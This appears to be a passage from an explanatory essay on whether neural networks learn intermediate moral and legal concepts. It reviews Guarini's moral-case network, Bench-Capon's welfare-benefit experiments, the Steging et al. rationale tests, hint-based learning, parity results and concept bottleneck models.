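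The first direction separated permissible from impermissible cases, as expected, since the output unit has to compute the verdict from these same hidden units. The order of cases along this direction is more informative, and it emerged without anyone labelling any two cases as similar. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

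The fifth direction is the best candidate for an intermediate concept that Guarini had not supplied. Permissible cases involving self-defence, many innocent lives saved, freedom from a burden or the relief of extreme suffering all scored high on it, and some combinations scored higher still. One could call this concept "strong justification". But Guarini changed only the network's inputs, and did not check whether an untrained network would group the phrases in the same way. He also did not shift a hidden state along this direction to see whether the verdict changed, so although the concept may be present, there is no evidence that the network uses it.

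*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) reports a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so escapes nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it was trained to do, but the hidden state it produced for this case was closer to those of the permissible cases as a group than to those of the impermissible ones.

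"Closer" means closer in Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for a group's spread. The distance from a hidden state h to a group with average μ is √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where Σ describes how the group's members vary. In one dimension, this is the ordinary distance from the average divided by the group's standard deviation. A point 6 units from the average of a group with standard deviation 3 is at distance 2, while a point 4 units from the average of a group with standard deviation 1 is at distance 4.

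Guarini's explanation is that freedom from a burden outweighs killing in the weights leading into the hidden layer, and that the weights leading out of it reverse the balance. This is hard to reconcile with his own picture, in which the case already lies on the impermissible side of the first direction, because he computed that direction from the hidden states alone, without the outgoing weights. A simpler explanation is that the output unit depends on a single direction in the hidden space, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses all 24 dimensions, some of which may have little to do with the verdict. The permissible cases may also be more varied, which would reduce a borderline case's Mahalanobis distance to them. Guarini accepts that another measure might give a different result.

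### What the network shows about Dancy

Guarini interprets the network in terms of contributory standards. On this view, "killing is wrong" means that killing always counts against an act, though self-defence may outweigh it. How much killing counts can vary from case to case, but not the direction in which it counts. (A total standard, by contrast, would make every killing wrong whatever else was true.)

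He uses the hidden states to make what seems a sound but limited argument against a view he calls ultra holism, on which killing-to-escape-a-burden counts against an act as a single unit and its parts contribute nothing separately. If the network worked this way, it would be a mystery why adding killing to a case reliably moves it one way and adding freedom from a burden moves it the other. It would also be a mystery how the network classified new combinations, since it would have had to store each one separately.

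Dancy holds a more moderate holism, in which features can have a default direction that the context can reverse or cancel. Guarini argues against this view with a thought experiment. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and everyone else will die unless they get past him. In one version they have to kill him, in another they have to wound him gravely, and in the last they need only ask him to make an effort. Killing him seems much more like wounding him than like asking him. If the need to save everyone had cancelled the reason against killing, nothing would count against killing him, and it should seem more like asking him. So killing still counts against the act even when it is justified.

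The example is good, but it doesn't involve the network, and Dancy can accept its conclusion. Holism requires only that some features change direction in some contexts, and killing need not be one of them. Guarini grants that default reasons can accommodate the cave example. He still objects to Dancy's test for default reasons, under which a feature needs explaining only when it departs from its default, because some people need an explanation of why killing *still* counts in the cave.

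Dancy could also object that Guarini wrote the labels. If Guarini treats killing as always counting against an act, a network trained on his labels will tend to do so too. A particularist could write a training set in which the same phrase counts in favour of an act in some contexts and against it in others, and a network with a hidden layer could learn that as well. The experiment therefore gives evidence about the pattern in one philosopher's judgements, but can't show whether every moral pattern is like it.

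### Changing one's mind about a case

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that a network might manage "nontrivial case classification" without principles, but that reclassification, in which people change their verdicts, was more problematic. Wallach reports that the first network could not produce a principle or give a rationale for its answers.

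Guarini's account of how people revise their verdicts relies on contrast cases, which are pairs of cases that differ in only one or two respects. Someone who would let the violinist die but forbid the abortion can ask how the two cases differ. If the answer is that one is a killing, she has to decide whether that difference justifies opposite verdicts, and change one of them if it doesn't. To decide, she has to isolate the difference and make a general claim about how much it matters, and that claim is something like a contributory principle. This is why Guarini thinks particularists underestimate principles, even if people can classify cases without them.

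The network has no comparable procedure. Guarini could relabel the abortion case and retrain the network, which would probably change its answer, but then he would have done the reclassifying himself. The network lacks a step that makes the knowledge it contains available for its own use. Guarini suggests, but did not build, a second, higher-level process that could take the hidden states as input and make their implicit standards explicit. A case labelled impermissible but surrounded by permissible ones might then show where a person is open to persuasion.

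A network would have to work with a few cases at a time, as people do. Guarini points out that 100 cases allow a million statements of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". No one could consciously check them all for consistency, but people can think about and argue over a contrast between two cases.

Learning a new concept can change many verdicts at once. In Guarini's example, Jack rapes Jill and Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions of the two cases share no features, but someone who has learned what autonomy is will see that both acts violate it. People can make this change suddenly, whereas retraining a network on redescribed versions of all its old cases is slow. A separate system might detect violations of autonomy and add them to each description, and the network might then need only a handful of new examples to update. Guarini calls this proposal sketchy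 and too simple.

### "In self-defence" as an input

The network receives the terms "in self-defence", "innocent" and "imposed burden" as input, so it never has to infer them from the facts of the case. Whoever wrote the case had already done that. A probe could detect self-defence perfectly from the raw input, so detecting it in the hidden states would show only that the network had kept that information. Guarini acknowledges that he gave the network the features it was supposed to use.

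This also makes the small number of training cases less impressive. The 59 cases are a tiny fraction of the 2 × 2 × 2¹⁴ = 65,536 that the vocabulary allows if each motive and consequence can be present or absent. But 16 numbers might be enough to classify them all: a weight for killing, one for each of the 14 motives and consequences, and a threshold. Guarini does not compare his network with a model this simple. He couldn't reliably train the network with fewer than 24 hidden units, but that may be more because remembering a sequence of phrases is hard than because the moral problem is.

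Guarini describes his network as crude and toy-like, but reasonably defends such models because they are clear enough to criticise. The network shows that a system can learn to weigh reasons that someone else has identified, from a few dozen cases and without a written principle. To test whether it could also identify those reasons itself, a researcher would have to replace "in self-defence" with the facts behind it, much as with the refugee camp in the simulated war.

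## Networks that decide legal cases correctly without the legal concept

Welfare law offers an easier version of this test, because its facts are simpler than those of a killing. In the early 1990s, people trying to automate legal decisions kept meeting the problem of open texture, which is that nobody can say in advance exactly which cases a term such as "reasonable" covers. Neural networks seemed to avoid the problem, since they needed only decided cases and no analysis of the term. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) asked whether networks could decide such cases correctly, whether they did so on acceptable grounds, and whether a person could recover the rules by examining the networks. He invented the rules himself, because in a real and poorly understood area of law nobody could have said whether a network's grounds were the right ones.

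### Six conditions for a hospital-visit benefit

The imaginary benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant is entitled to it if six conditions all hold:

- Age: the applicant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
- Contributions: the applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
- Marriage: the applicant is the patient's spouse.
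- Residence: the applicant is not absent from the UK.
- Capital: the applicant has no more than £3,000.
- Distance: the hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

"Pensionable age" is a simple intermediate concept, which officials infer from age and sex and then use to decide entitlement. The distance condition has no everyday name and is harder to learn, because neither distance nor the patient's status counts for or against the applicant on its own. For example, a woman who lives 70 miles away qualifies if her husband is an out-patient but not if he is an in-patient.

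The six conditions depend on 12 facts. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether they would make the networks perform worse, for a total of 64 input features. He trained each network on 2,400 cases, half of them with entitled applicants. The other 1,200 were in six groups of 200, each built to fail a different condition, with the remaining facts chosen at random. Most of these applicants therefore failed several conditions at once. Such cases are called "ordinary" below.

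On 2,000 new ordinary cases, networks with one, two and three hidden layers scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%. He then took applicants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved nearly all of them, including small children. The three-layer network, which had the lowest score, did respond to age, but it approved people who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. Distance did not affect any network's answer.

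### Why four conditions are almost enough

A network can ignore two conditions and still be right 99% of the time because an applicant who fails one condition usually fails another. Bench-Capon worked this out on the assumption that a condition left to chance fails half the time. A network that knew only the marriage condition would reject the 200 cases built to fail it and half of the other 1,000, which makes 700 of the 1,200. If it knew k conditions, the number of cases it wrongly approved would be

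1,200 × (6 − k)/6 × (1/2)^k.

For k = 4 this is 400/16 = 25. The network would also approve all 1,200 entitled applicants, so it would decide 2,375 of the 2,400 cases correctly, or 98.95%. A fifth condition would correct only about 19 more cases.

A training set of killings could have the same defect. If most of the unjustified killings in it involved no threat, and were also unnecessary and disproportionate, a network could classify the killings very accurately based only on whether there was a threat.

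To test whether the training cases had caused the problem, he built a different set in which every rejected applicant failed exactly one condition. After training on these "single-failure" cases, the networks with one and two hidden layers scored about 98% on new cases of the same type, but the network with three never got much above 80%. The first two networks now approved women from 45 and men from 50, which is the correct five-year difference but at the wrong ages. Their response to distance was also roughly right, though it changed at 40 miles instead of 50.

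The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on ordinary cases both before and after this retraining, so one could not tell from that score whether a network took age into account.

### 2,400 chosen cases against 50,000 ordinary ones

The 1993 networks may have seen too few cases. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and added training sets of 50,000 cases. They ran every version 50 times on fresh data. They also built test sets in which five conditions always hold and only the remaining one varies. A network that approved everyone would score 42.5% on their age test and 50% on their distance test.

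These are the average scores, in per cent, of the network with one hidden layer:

| Training set | Ordinary cases | Single-failure cases | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

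The network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases did no better on distance than one that approved everyone. Failure to learn age and distance cannot fully explain its 72% score on single-failure cases. A network that ignored those two conditions but applied the other four perfectly would approve every entitled applicant and reject two-thirds of the rest, scoring 83%. The trained network must have learned some of the other four only roughly, perhaps by accepting three years of contributions.

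Twenty times as many ordinary cases helped surprisingly little, because very few of them contain the information about age or distance that a network needs. In the replication's data, an applicant with random facts has paid enough contributions with a probability of 6/32 and has little enough capital with a probability of about 0.3. The chance of passing all four of the easier conditions is then 6/32 × 0.3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 1.4%. As a result, only about six of 2,400 ordinary training cases, and about 117 of 50,000, fail only on age or distance, compared with 400 in a single-failure set of 2,400.

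This probably explains why training on 2,400 single-failure cases produced much better scores on both dedicated tests than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. It also makes the 99.80% less impressive, because a network that applied the four easier conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would score about 99.8% on ordinary cases in these data.

Of the two networks trained on 2,400 cases, the worse one had the higher ordinary score, 98.97% against 96.13%. Networks of this size could learn the age and distance conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant features, networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases scored about 98% or more on every test.

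Bench-Capon thought that the single-failure training set might be more like real claims, since people seldom apply for a benefit they have no hope of getting. He was rightly cautious about this, because it assumes that claimants understand the rules, and someone who doesn't know the rules cannot check whether claimants understand them.

### Imputability in Dutch tort law

The same three researchers also tried a real law with a concept closer to morality. Under article 6:162 of the Dutch civil code, someone who commits an unlawful act against another person must repair the damage if the act can be imputed to him, roughly meaning that he has to answer for it. The code gives three grounds for imputing an act: it was his fault, the law makes him answerable for its cause, or common opinion does. A six-year-old who throws a stone through a neighbour's window has caused damage, but Dutch law does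 not impute the act to him.

Steging and colleagues described each case by ten yes-or-no facts. A duty to repair exists when there is damage, the act caused it, the act was unlawful and imputable, and any statutory duty it violated was meant to prevent that sort of damage. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, 112 involve a duty to repair.

Any one of three grounds is enough to establish imputability, so the concept is more like ownership in Ross's account than like self-defence. But the networks had to learn only one conclusion that follows from it.

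The imputability test contains 128 cases in which everything except imputability is in order. The three grounds can combine in eight ways, and 16 combinations of the other facts meet all the other requirements. Only one of the eight ways has no ground at all, so 16 of the 128 cases are non-imputable. (The paper's formulas swap the names "imputability" and "unlawfulness", as one can see from the text of the code in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* by Steging, Renooij and colleagues. The sizes of the test sets show that the tests themselves have the right names.)

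After training on 500 cases, about 35% of the possible ones, the networks scored 98% to 99% on a general test. They scored 91% to 94% on the imputability test, not much better than the 87.5% they would have scored by finding a duty to repair in every case.

The paper gives a second figure, which does not fit these scores. It reports that the network with three hidden layers had an average output of 0.875 on the non-imputable cases, where the correct output is 0, and concludes that the network wrongly found a duty in 87.5% of them. It also reports an average output of 1 on the imputable cases, so the errors should all be among the 16. On that assumption, each figure implies a different error rate:

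| Reported figure | Accuracy on all 128 cases | Wrong answers among the 16 | Error rate on the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output of 0.875 (three layers) | 89.1% | 14.0 | 87.5% |
| Test accuracy, one layer | 91.22% | 11.2 | 70% |
| Test accuracy, two layers | 94.38% | 7.2 | 45% |
| Test accuracy, three layers | 91.45% | 10.9 | 68% |

Hesitant outputs such as 0.6 cannot explain the difference. If the three-layer network was right about 32% of the non-imputable cases, its output was below 0.5 on that 32%, so its average over all 16 was at most 0.84.

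The accuracies are probably the more reliable figures. 0.875 is also the share of imputable cases in the test set, so it may be in the table by mistake. The same table gives an average output of 0.018 on lawful acts, which make up 56 of the 168 cases in the unlawfulness test. That would mean about one wrong answer and an accuracy of about 99.4%, but the paper reports 93%. The paper's conclusion that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability" holds for the networks with one and three layers, which got fewer than half of the 16 cases right, but it is too strong for the network with two layers.

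Those averages may overstate how well the networks did on unseen cases. Half of the 500 training cases involved a duty, and the 500 covered 362 (35.35%) of the 1,024 possible cases. That is exactly the number covered by all 112 cases with a duty and 250 of the 912 without. If the training sets were made up this way, each contained on average only four or five of the 16 cases in which imputability alone decided the outcome. Assuming that the three-layer network got those right, it was wrong about nearly all of the eleven or twelve missing from its training set.

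With 5,000 training cases, the networks scored 100% or nearly 100% on every test. But those cases included all 1,024 possibilities, so the tests contained no new cases. Steging and colleagues point out that a lookup table would probably have been enough.

### A test for people who already know the answer

Steging and colleagues generalised their procedure into a method with three steps:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if it is high enough.
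2. Use expert knowledge to design test sets, each aimed at one part of the correct reasoning.
3. Compare the network's answers on these sets with the correct answers.

They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time. The method needs no access to a network's weights, so it works on any system that answers questions about cases.

If a network gives the same verdict whether or not an act is imputable, it is not using imputability to reach that verdict. It could still represent the concept, since neither experiment probed the hidden states for it. Passing the test is weaker evidence about whether a network uses the concept than failing it, especially when the test is small. A network could pass the imputability test by memorising 128 answers, so it matters how many of the test cases were in the training set.

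The second step has a serious limitation, because the tester has to know the concept before designing a test for it. Bench-Capon recognised in 1993 that he could tell his networks ignored age and distance only because he had written those conditions himself. Someone without the rules would have had a network that was 99% accurate and apparently based on four sensible conditions, with no sign that anything was missing. Likewise, nobody could have built a dedicated test for the continuous combat function before the ICRC introduced that concept. When people disagree about a concept, as Walzer and McMahan do about who is liable to attack, the tester also has to choose a side before marking the answers.

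Bench-Capon tried to find the missing concepts by training a network backwards, with entitlement as the input and the 64 features as the outputs. A feature unrelated to entitlement should come out at about 0.5. Marriage came out at 0.995 and absence from the UK at 0.016, so both were easy to identify as relevant. But two irrelevant features were further from 0.5 than sex, which is relevant. Distance and patient type, also relevant, came out at 0.56 and 0.41. The right value of each depends on the other, so each looks unimportant on its own. This method recovered most of the relevant features, but not the concepts that combined them.

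Later techniques have a similar weakness. *Rationale discovery and explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) uses SHAP and LIME, two standard ways of estimating how much each feature contributed to an answer, to examine what networks had learned. High scores for age and sex would show that both matter to the network, but not whether it sets the age thresholds for the two sexes at 60 and 65 or at 45 and 50.

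Experts can also help by explaining individual cases. Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which Možina and colleagues used the welfare cases to train a program that learns written rules. Whenever it misclassified certain cases, an expert explained why those applicants failed. After six explanations, the program's rules were highly accurate, and the only flaw was a slightly wrong threshold for distance. The program was not a neural network. It also had the labelled cases, so the result doesn't show what six explanations could achieve alone, but it suggests that a few sentences from someone who knows the concept can replace many labelled cases.

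### Fair trials, with missing and mistaken facts

Courts do not supply 50,000 consistent and complete cases. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) later tested the method on data with these limitations and added a fourth step, which is to retrain the network on cases designed to correct the weaknesses that the tests reveal.

They used the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had already drawn a diagram of how the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated this right. The diagram has 32 basic facts at the bottom, 14 intermediate factors above them, and five issues above those. If all five issues are true, there is a violation. Lindahl and Odelstad found much the same layered structure in legal concepts generally.

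The researchers generated 5,000 artificial cases from the diagram and gave the network only the basic facts and the verdict. They scored it on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. It got 99.49 on ordinary cases, but only 93.09 and 94.94 on tests of the two most complicated issues. After training on 5,000 cases in which every non-violation failed on a single issue, it got 98.34 and 99.08 on those tests, and its score on ordinary cases rose to 99.90.

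So the network was much better at this task than the earlier networks had been at judging age and distance, which left fewer errors for the redesigned training set to correct. The redesign helped most when the training set was small, as real legal datasets usually are. To imitate inconsistent case law, the researchers also reversed some of the facts at random and kept the original verdicts. The redesigned set still tended to give better results on the dedicated tests until about 40% of the facts were wrong.

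This is encouraging, but the remedy depends on made-up cases. A researcher with the diagram can generate any number of trials that fail on exactly one issue, but someone working with real judgments has to find such trials, and lawyers have to read each judgment to extract its facts. The dedicated tests also covered only the five issues and did not separately test the 14 factors below them, so a network might still have been getting some of those factors wrong.

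### Language models and lying witnesses

A language model is trained on legal definitions as well as decided cases, so it may fail in different ways. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tested seven models on puzzles about witnesses. Suppose Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and Charlie says that Bob is lying. The intended answer is to believe Alice, because Charlie has discredited the only witness against her. In a chain like this, we should believe the first witness whenever the number of witnesses is odd.

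A program generated the puzzles from lists of 474 names and 90 statements, so the models could not have memorised the answers from a published test. The program could also make puzzles harder by adding witnesses. The models often failed even on simple puzzles, and models designed for reasoning made mistakes on harder ones. On chains of one to 25 witnesses, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini was right 54.38% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have scored 52%.

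Some of these failures may be due to the wording. The puzzles include the instruction that witnesses "should be believed unless there is testimony that they are lying". Taken literally, this means we should not believe Alice, because Bob has testified against her, whatever Charlie says about Bob. A model that followed the instruction literally would also score 52%, because it would be right about a lone witness and every chain with an even number of witnesses, but wrong about every odd chain of three or more.

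All seven models date from January 2025 or earlier, and their successors are much better at reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The puzzles also test whether a model can apply a rule it has been given, whereas the networks in the welfare and tort experiments had to work out the rule from verdicts. A model that understands what it is to discredit a witness could still fail at a chain of 20 witnesses because it lost count.

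The researchers also used puzzles in which several chains of witnesses attack the first witness. The right answer was "yes" in only 8.85% of these, so a model that always answered "no" would have been about 91% accurate without considering the testimony. Partly for this reason, they also reported a measure that gives such a model no credit.

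## Giving the network the concept as a label

The welfare and tort-law networks had to learn the law's concepts from verdicts alone, and often missed some. A more direct approach is to label the concepts too, so that each training case includes a human's answers to both "was this killing necessary?" and "was it wrong?" In *Knowledge Matters* (2016; first version 2013), Gülçehre and Bengio tested how much such labels help, using shapes instead of moral cases. The experiment was motivated by Bengio's suspicion that hardly anyone discovers abstract concepts alone, and that people mostly learn them through hints from others who already have them.

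### Three small shapes

Each image in the experiment is a black-and-white grid of 64 × 64 pixels, divided into 64 blocks. Three of the blocks contain a small shape like a Tetris piece, in one of four rotations and one of two sizes. The network has to determine whether all three shapes are of the same kind, and guessing gives an error rate of about 50%. There are ten kinds of shape, and the kind is the intermediate concept.

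The network has two parts. The lower part processes one block at a time and produces 11 numbers, one for each kind of shape and one for an empty block. The upper part takes all 64 × 11 = 704 numbers and gives the answer. With hints, Gülçehre and Bengio first trained the lower part on 64 labels per image, one for the content of each block, and then trained the upper part on the final answers. Without hints, both parts learned together from the final answers.

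These are the error rates on new images, in per cent:

| Method | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
| Standard image-recognition network | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Decision tree | 48.6 | 49.4 | 49.9 |

The two-part network without hints made no errors on its training images, so it had memorised many of them without learning the task. After a long search for good settings, a larger version reduced its error on new images to 6.7%.

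Each half of the task is easy to learn on its own. The lower part learned to recognise the shapes perfectly after one pass through 40,000 images, and a simple network given the kinds of shape as input learned to compare them without error. The difficulty was learning both halves at once from a single yes-or-no answer.

The network also needed the hints only briefly. After one pass through 40,000 images with hints, it still got 39% of new images wrong. Gülçehre and Bengio then removed the hints and continued training on the final answers only, and the error was zero by the 18th pass, because the hints had moved the weights to a point from which the network could learn from the final answers alone.

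This comparison favours the hints, because 40,000 images with hints carry about 2.6 million labels. Most of these labels are "empty", and a program produced them all at no cost. A person would have had to name and locate three shapes per image, or 120,000 shapes. Even so, training on more final answers did not make up for the lack of hints. In a separate run with different settings, a network without hints saw more than a million new images and still got 27.5% wrong.

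Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task without hints. They used four techniques that had become standard, including batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a similar range during training. With 80,000 images, their network had an error of 1%, although it had 98.5% fewer weights than the large version from *Knowledge Matters*. With 486,000 images, it solved the task completely. The original failure was therefore partly due to the training methods of 2013, and the same may be true of other concepts that networks have failed to learn.

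The researchers then made the task harder. Each image now contained eight symbols of four kinds, and the network had to say whether all eight could be sorted into matching pairs. ResNet-34, a well-known image-recognition network, averaged 79% after 100 million images. The researchers' own network, TypeNet, reached 100% without any labels for the symbols. But they had designed it after noticing that counting the symbols of each kind would solve the task, and it adds up evidence for each kind across the whole image. TypeNet therefore still benefited from human knowledge of the right concept, which was built into its architecture instead of supplied as labels.

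### When every fact reverses the answer

The shape task is hard partly because finding one of the shapes gives the network almost no information about the answer. The extreme case is parity, which is whether the number of true facts in a list is odd or even. Changing any one fact reverses the answer. The distance condition in Bench-Capon's hospital benefit was a parity of two facts, which is why neither distance nor the patient's status looked important on its own.

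Suppose the answer is the parity of 16 facts hidden among 32. A network that has found 15 of them is still right only half the time, because the last fact is as likely as not to reverse the answer. Training works by small improvements, and finding only some of the facts brings none. With d facts there are 2^d possible parities, one for each set of relevant facts. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that the slopes ∂E/∂w, which guide the training, have a variance across these parities of at most G²/2^d, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For 30 facts, 2^d is about a billion, so the slopes are almost the same whichever facts matter. In the paper's experiment with around 30 facts, a network with one hidden layer did no better than guessing.

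Short parities are much easier to learn. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that ordinary training can learn a parity of three facts among 50. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three facts from 50, compared with about 601 million ways to choose 16 from 32.

Moral rules can look like parities when their exceptions have exceptions. A killing is normally wrong, but it is permissible if the victim was attacking the killer. It is wrong again if the killer had provoked the attack, permissible if the killer had then backed away and the victim came after him, and wrong if backing away was a trick. The chain of lying witnesses alternates in the same way.

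But a chain of exceptions is easier to start learning than a parity, because a later fact matters only if all the earlier ones hold. Suppose each of the four facts is true in half the cases, independently of the others. A network that uses only whether there was an attack can classify 13 of the 16 combinations correctly by labelling every killing of an attacker permissible. If the label were a parity of the four facts, using one of them would get only eight combinations right.

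The chain is hard to learn because the later exceptions seldom affect the verdict. Whether the killer backed away changes the verdict in only two of the 16 combinations, so most verdicts give the network no information about it, much as most rejected pensioners gave Bench-Capon's networks no information about age. A label for "backed away" is informative in all 16. Since long parities must be rare in moral cases, this is probably the main reason to label concepts there.

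Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that in some cases a network can learn parity with intermediate labels but not without them. If 16 of 32 facts are relevant, the labels give the parity of each of eight pairs of relevant facts, then of each pair of those results, and so on. This makes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 answers, each of which depends on only two facts or two earlier answers. The network reads the facts and produces the 15 answers in order, and each answer becomes part of its input for the next. During training it receives the correct earlier answers, and afterwards it uses its own.

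The number of training steps needed for any given accuracy grows polynomially with d (like d³, for example) when the network gets these labels, and exponentially when it doesn't. Wies and colleagues also trained a Transformer, the type of network used for language models, on inputs of different lengths. On inputs of 32 facts, it learned the parity easily with the labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

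They extended the proof to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which sounds as if it must include morality. It depends on several assumptions, though:

- Someone has broken the problem into small steps, each of which depends on only a few earlier results, and has labelled all of them. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed handful of labels would help as much.
- The guarantee is for a simple recurrent network that may have to be very wide, and the parity experiments use facts that are true or false at random.
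- The proof that parity is unlearnable without labels covers training that uses all the data at every step. Training on a few examples at a time can learn parities if the initial weights are specially chosen.

The assumption about steps matters most. A particularist would say that moral judgement doesn't divide into steps like this, and the theorem gives no reason to think it does. The error rate of the final answer can also be as high as the sum of the error rates of the steps, so with 15 steps that each go wrong 1% of the time, the final answer could be wrong 15% of the time.

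A network may not need to keep producing the intermediate answers after learning from them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a parity with the steps written out, then learn to answer directly as training removes those steps. This is consistent with the brief hints in the shape experiment. It also means that the finished network's answers alone would show no trace of the concepts it learned from.

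Labels also do not guarantee that a network learns the concepts. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), a network was trained to sort, with labels for both the intermediate steps and the result. It found a way to produce the result without going through the steps, so its error on the result fell quickly while its error on the steps hardly fell.

### Computing the verdict from the concepts alone

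One way to stop a network from bypassing the concepts is to give the verdict no other source of information. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how to build such a network:

1. People label each training case x with k named concepts, c, as well as the final answer, y.
2. A network g turns the case into k scores, one for each concept: ĉ = g(x).
3. A second function f, usually much smaller, computes the answer from the scores and nothing else: ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

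Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions. In independent training, g learns to predict the human concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from those same labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns to predict the answer from g's scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets how much the concept error counts.

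They tested these models on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, with 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify a bird's species, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Training | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds misidentified |
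|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on knees and reduced it slightly on birds. It also made the models less dependent on proxies. For training, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path. They then changed the backgrounds for the test. The model without concepts misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the jointly trained model misidentified 48.2%. The background is a poor proxy for a concept such as black wings, because many species have black wings and the training photographs therefore show them against many backgrounds.

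The same paper has some evidence on whether a network forms these concepts on its own. Koh and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of networks that had never received concept labels. The probes got about 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the concept models. Ordinary training had therefore left a good deal of information about wings and beaks in the hidden states, though it was less accurate than what training on the concepts produced.

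The main attraction of the design is that a person can correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an X-ray is only a flaw in the image, she sets that score to zero, and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This shows directly that the model used those concepts, which a probe cannot show. But when they set λ very low in joint training, replacing the model's scores with the true values made its grades slightly worse, so the scores must have measured something other than the concepts they were named after.

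### Five concepts for self-defence, and the price of a sixth

A concept bottleneck for self-defence could use the five facts from the definition: threat (T), imminence (I), necessity (N), proportion (P) and provocation (V). The function g would take a description of a killing and output five probabilities. A lawyer could write f by hand as T × I × N × P × (1 − V), which gives the probability of self-defence if the five facts are independent.

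Suppose that for the woman with the lamp, g gives 0.97 for threat, 0.95 for imminence, 0.30 for necessity, 0.90 for proportion and 0.05 for provocation. Then f gives 0.24, and the model classifies the killing as wrong. The lawyer sees that the necessity score is too low, apparently because the model did not take the locked door into account. She changes that score to 1, whereas with an ordinary network she could only have marked the verdict as wrong. The result rises to 0.79, and the verdict becomes "permissible".

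Because f is a formula, it needs no labelled examples. The cost is in g. Suppose that reading a case takes five minutes, and each label takes one more:

| What people label | Cases | Labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Verdicts and five concepts | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1,833 |
| Verdicts and five concepts | 2,500 | 15,000 | 458 |
| A sixth concept, later | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

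Giving each case six times as many labels takes less than twice as long, because people read each case only once. The third row is based on Koh and colleagues' finding that, on knee X-rays, a concept model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. If the same were true of cases about killing, labelling concepts would more than halve the work. But Koh and colleagues found no such saving on bird photographs, and nobody knows whether cases about killing would be more like the X-rays or the birds.

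Suppose the team wants to use the model somewhere with a duty to retreat, and needs a sixth concept, whether the killer could have escaped safely. Including it from the start would have taken another 167 hours. Adding it later takes 1,000 hours, because someone has to read every case again. Some descriptions also won't include the necessary details, such as whether there was a back door. The team may manage with fewer cases, since g's inner layers already extract a lot about the scene, but it still needs some new labels from people who understand the concept.

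Labelling the concepts takes less effort per conclusion if they serve several purposes. A lawyer can write a second formula for whether the killer owes compensation and a third for whether a neighbour could have helped, and neither needs new labels. A team that labelled only verdicts would have to label each of these conclusions separately, so the concepts reduce the number of labels in the same way that Ross's reduce the number of rules.

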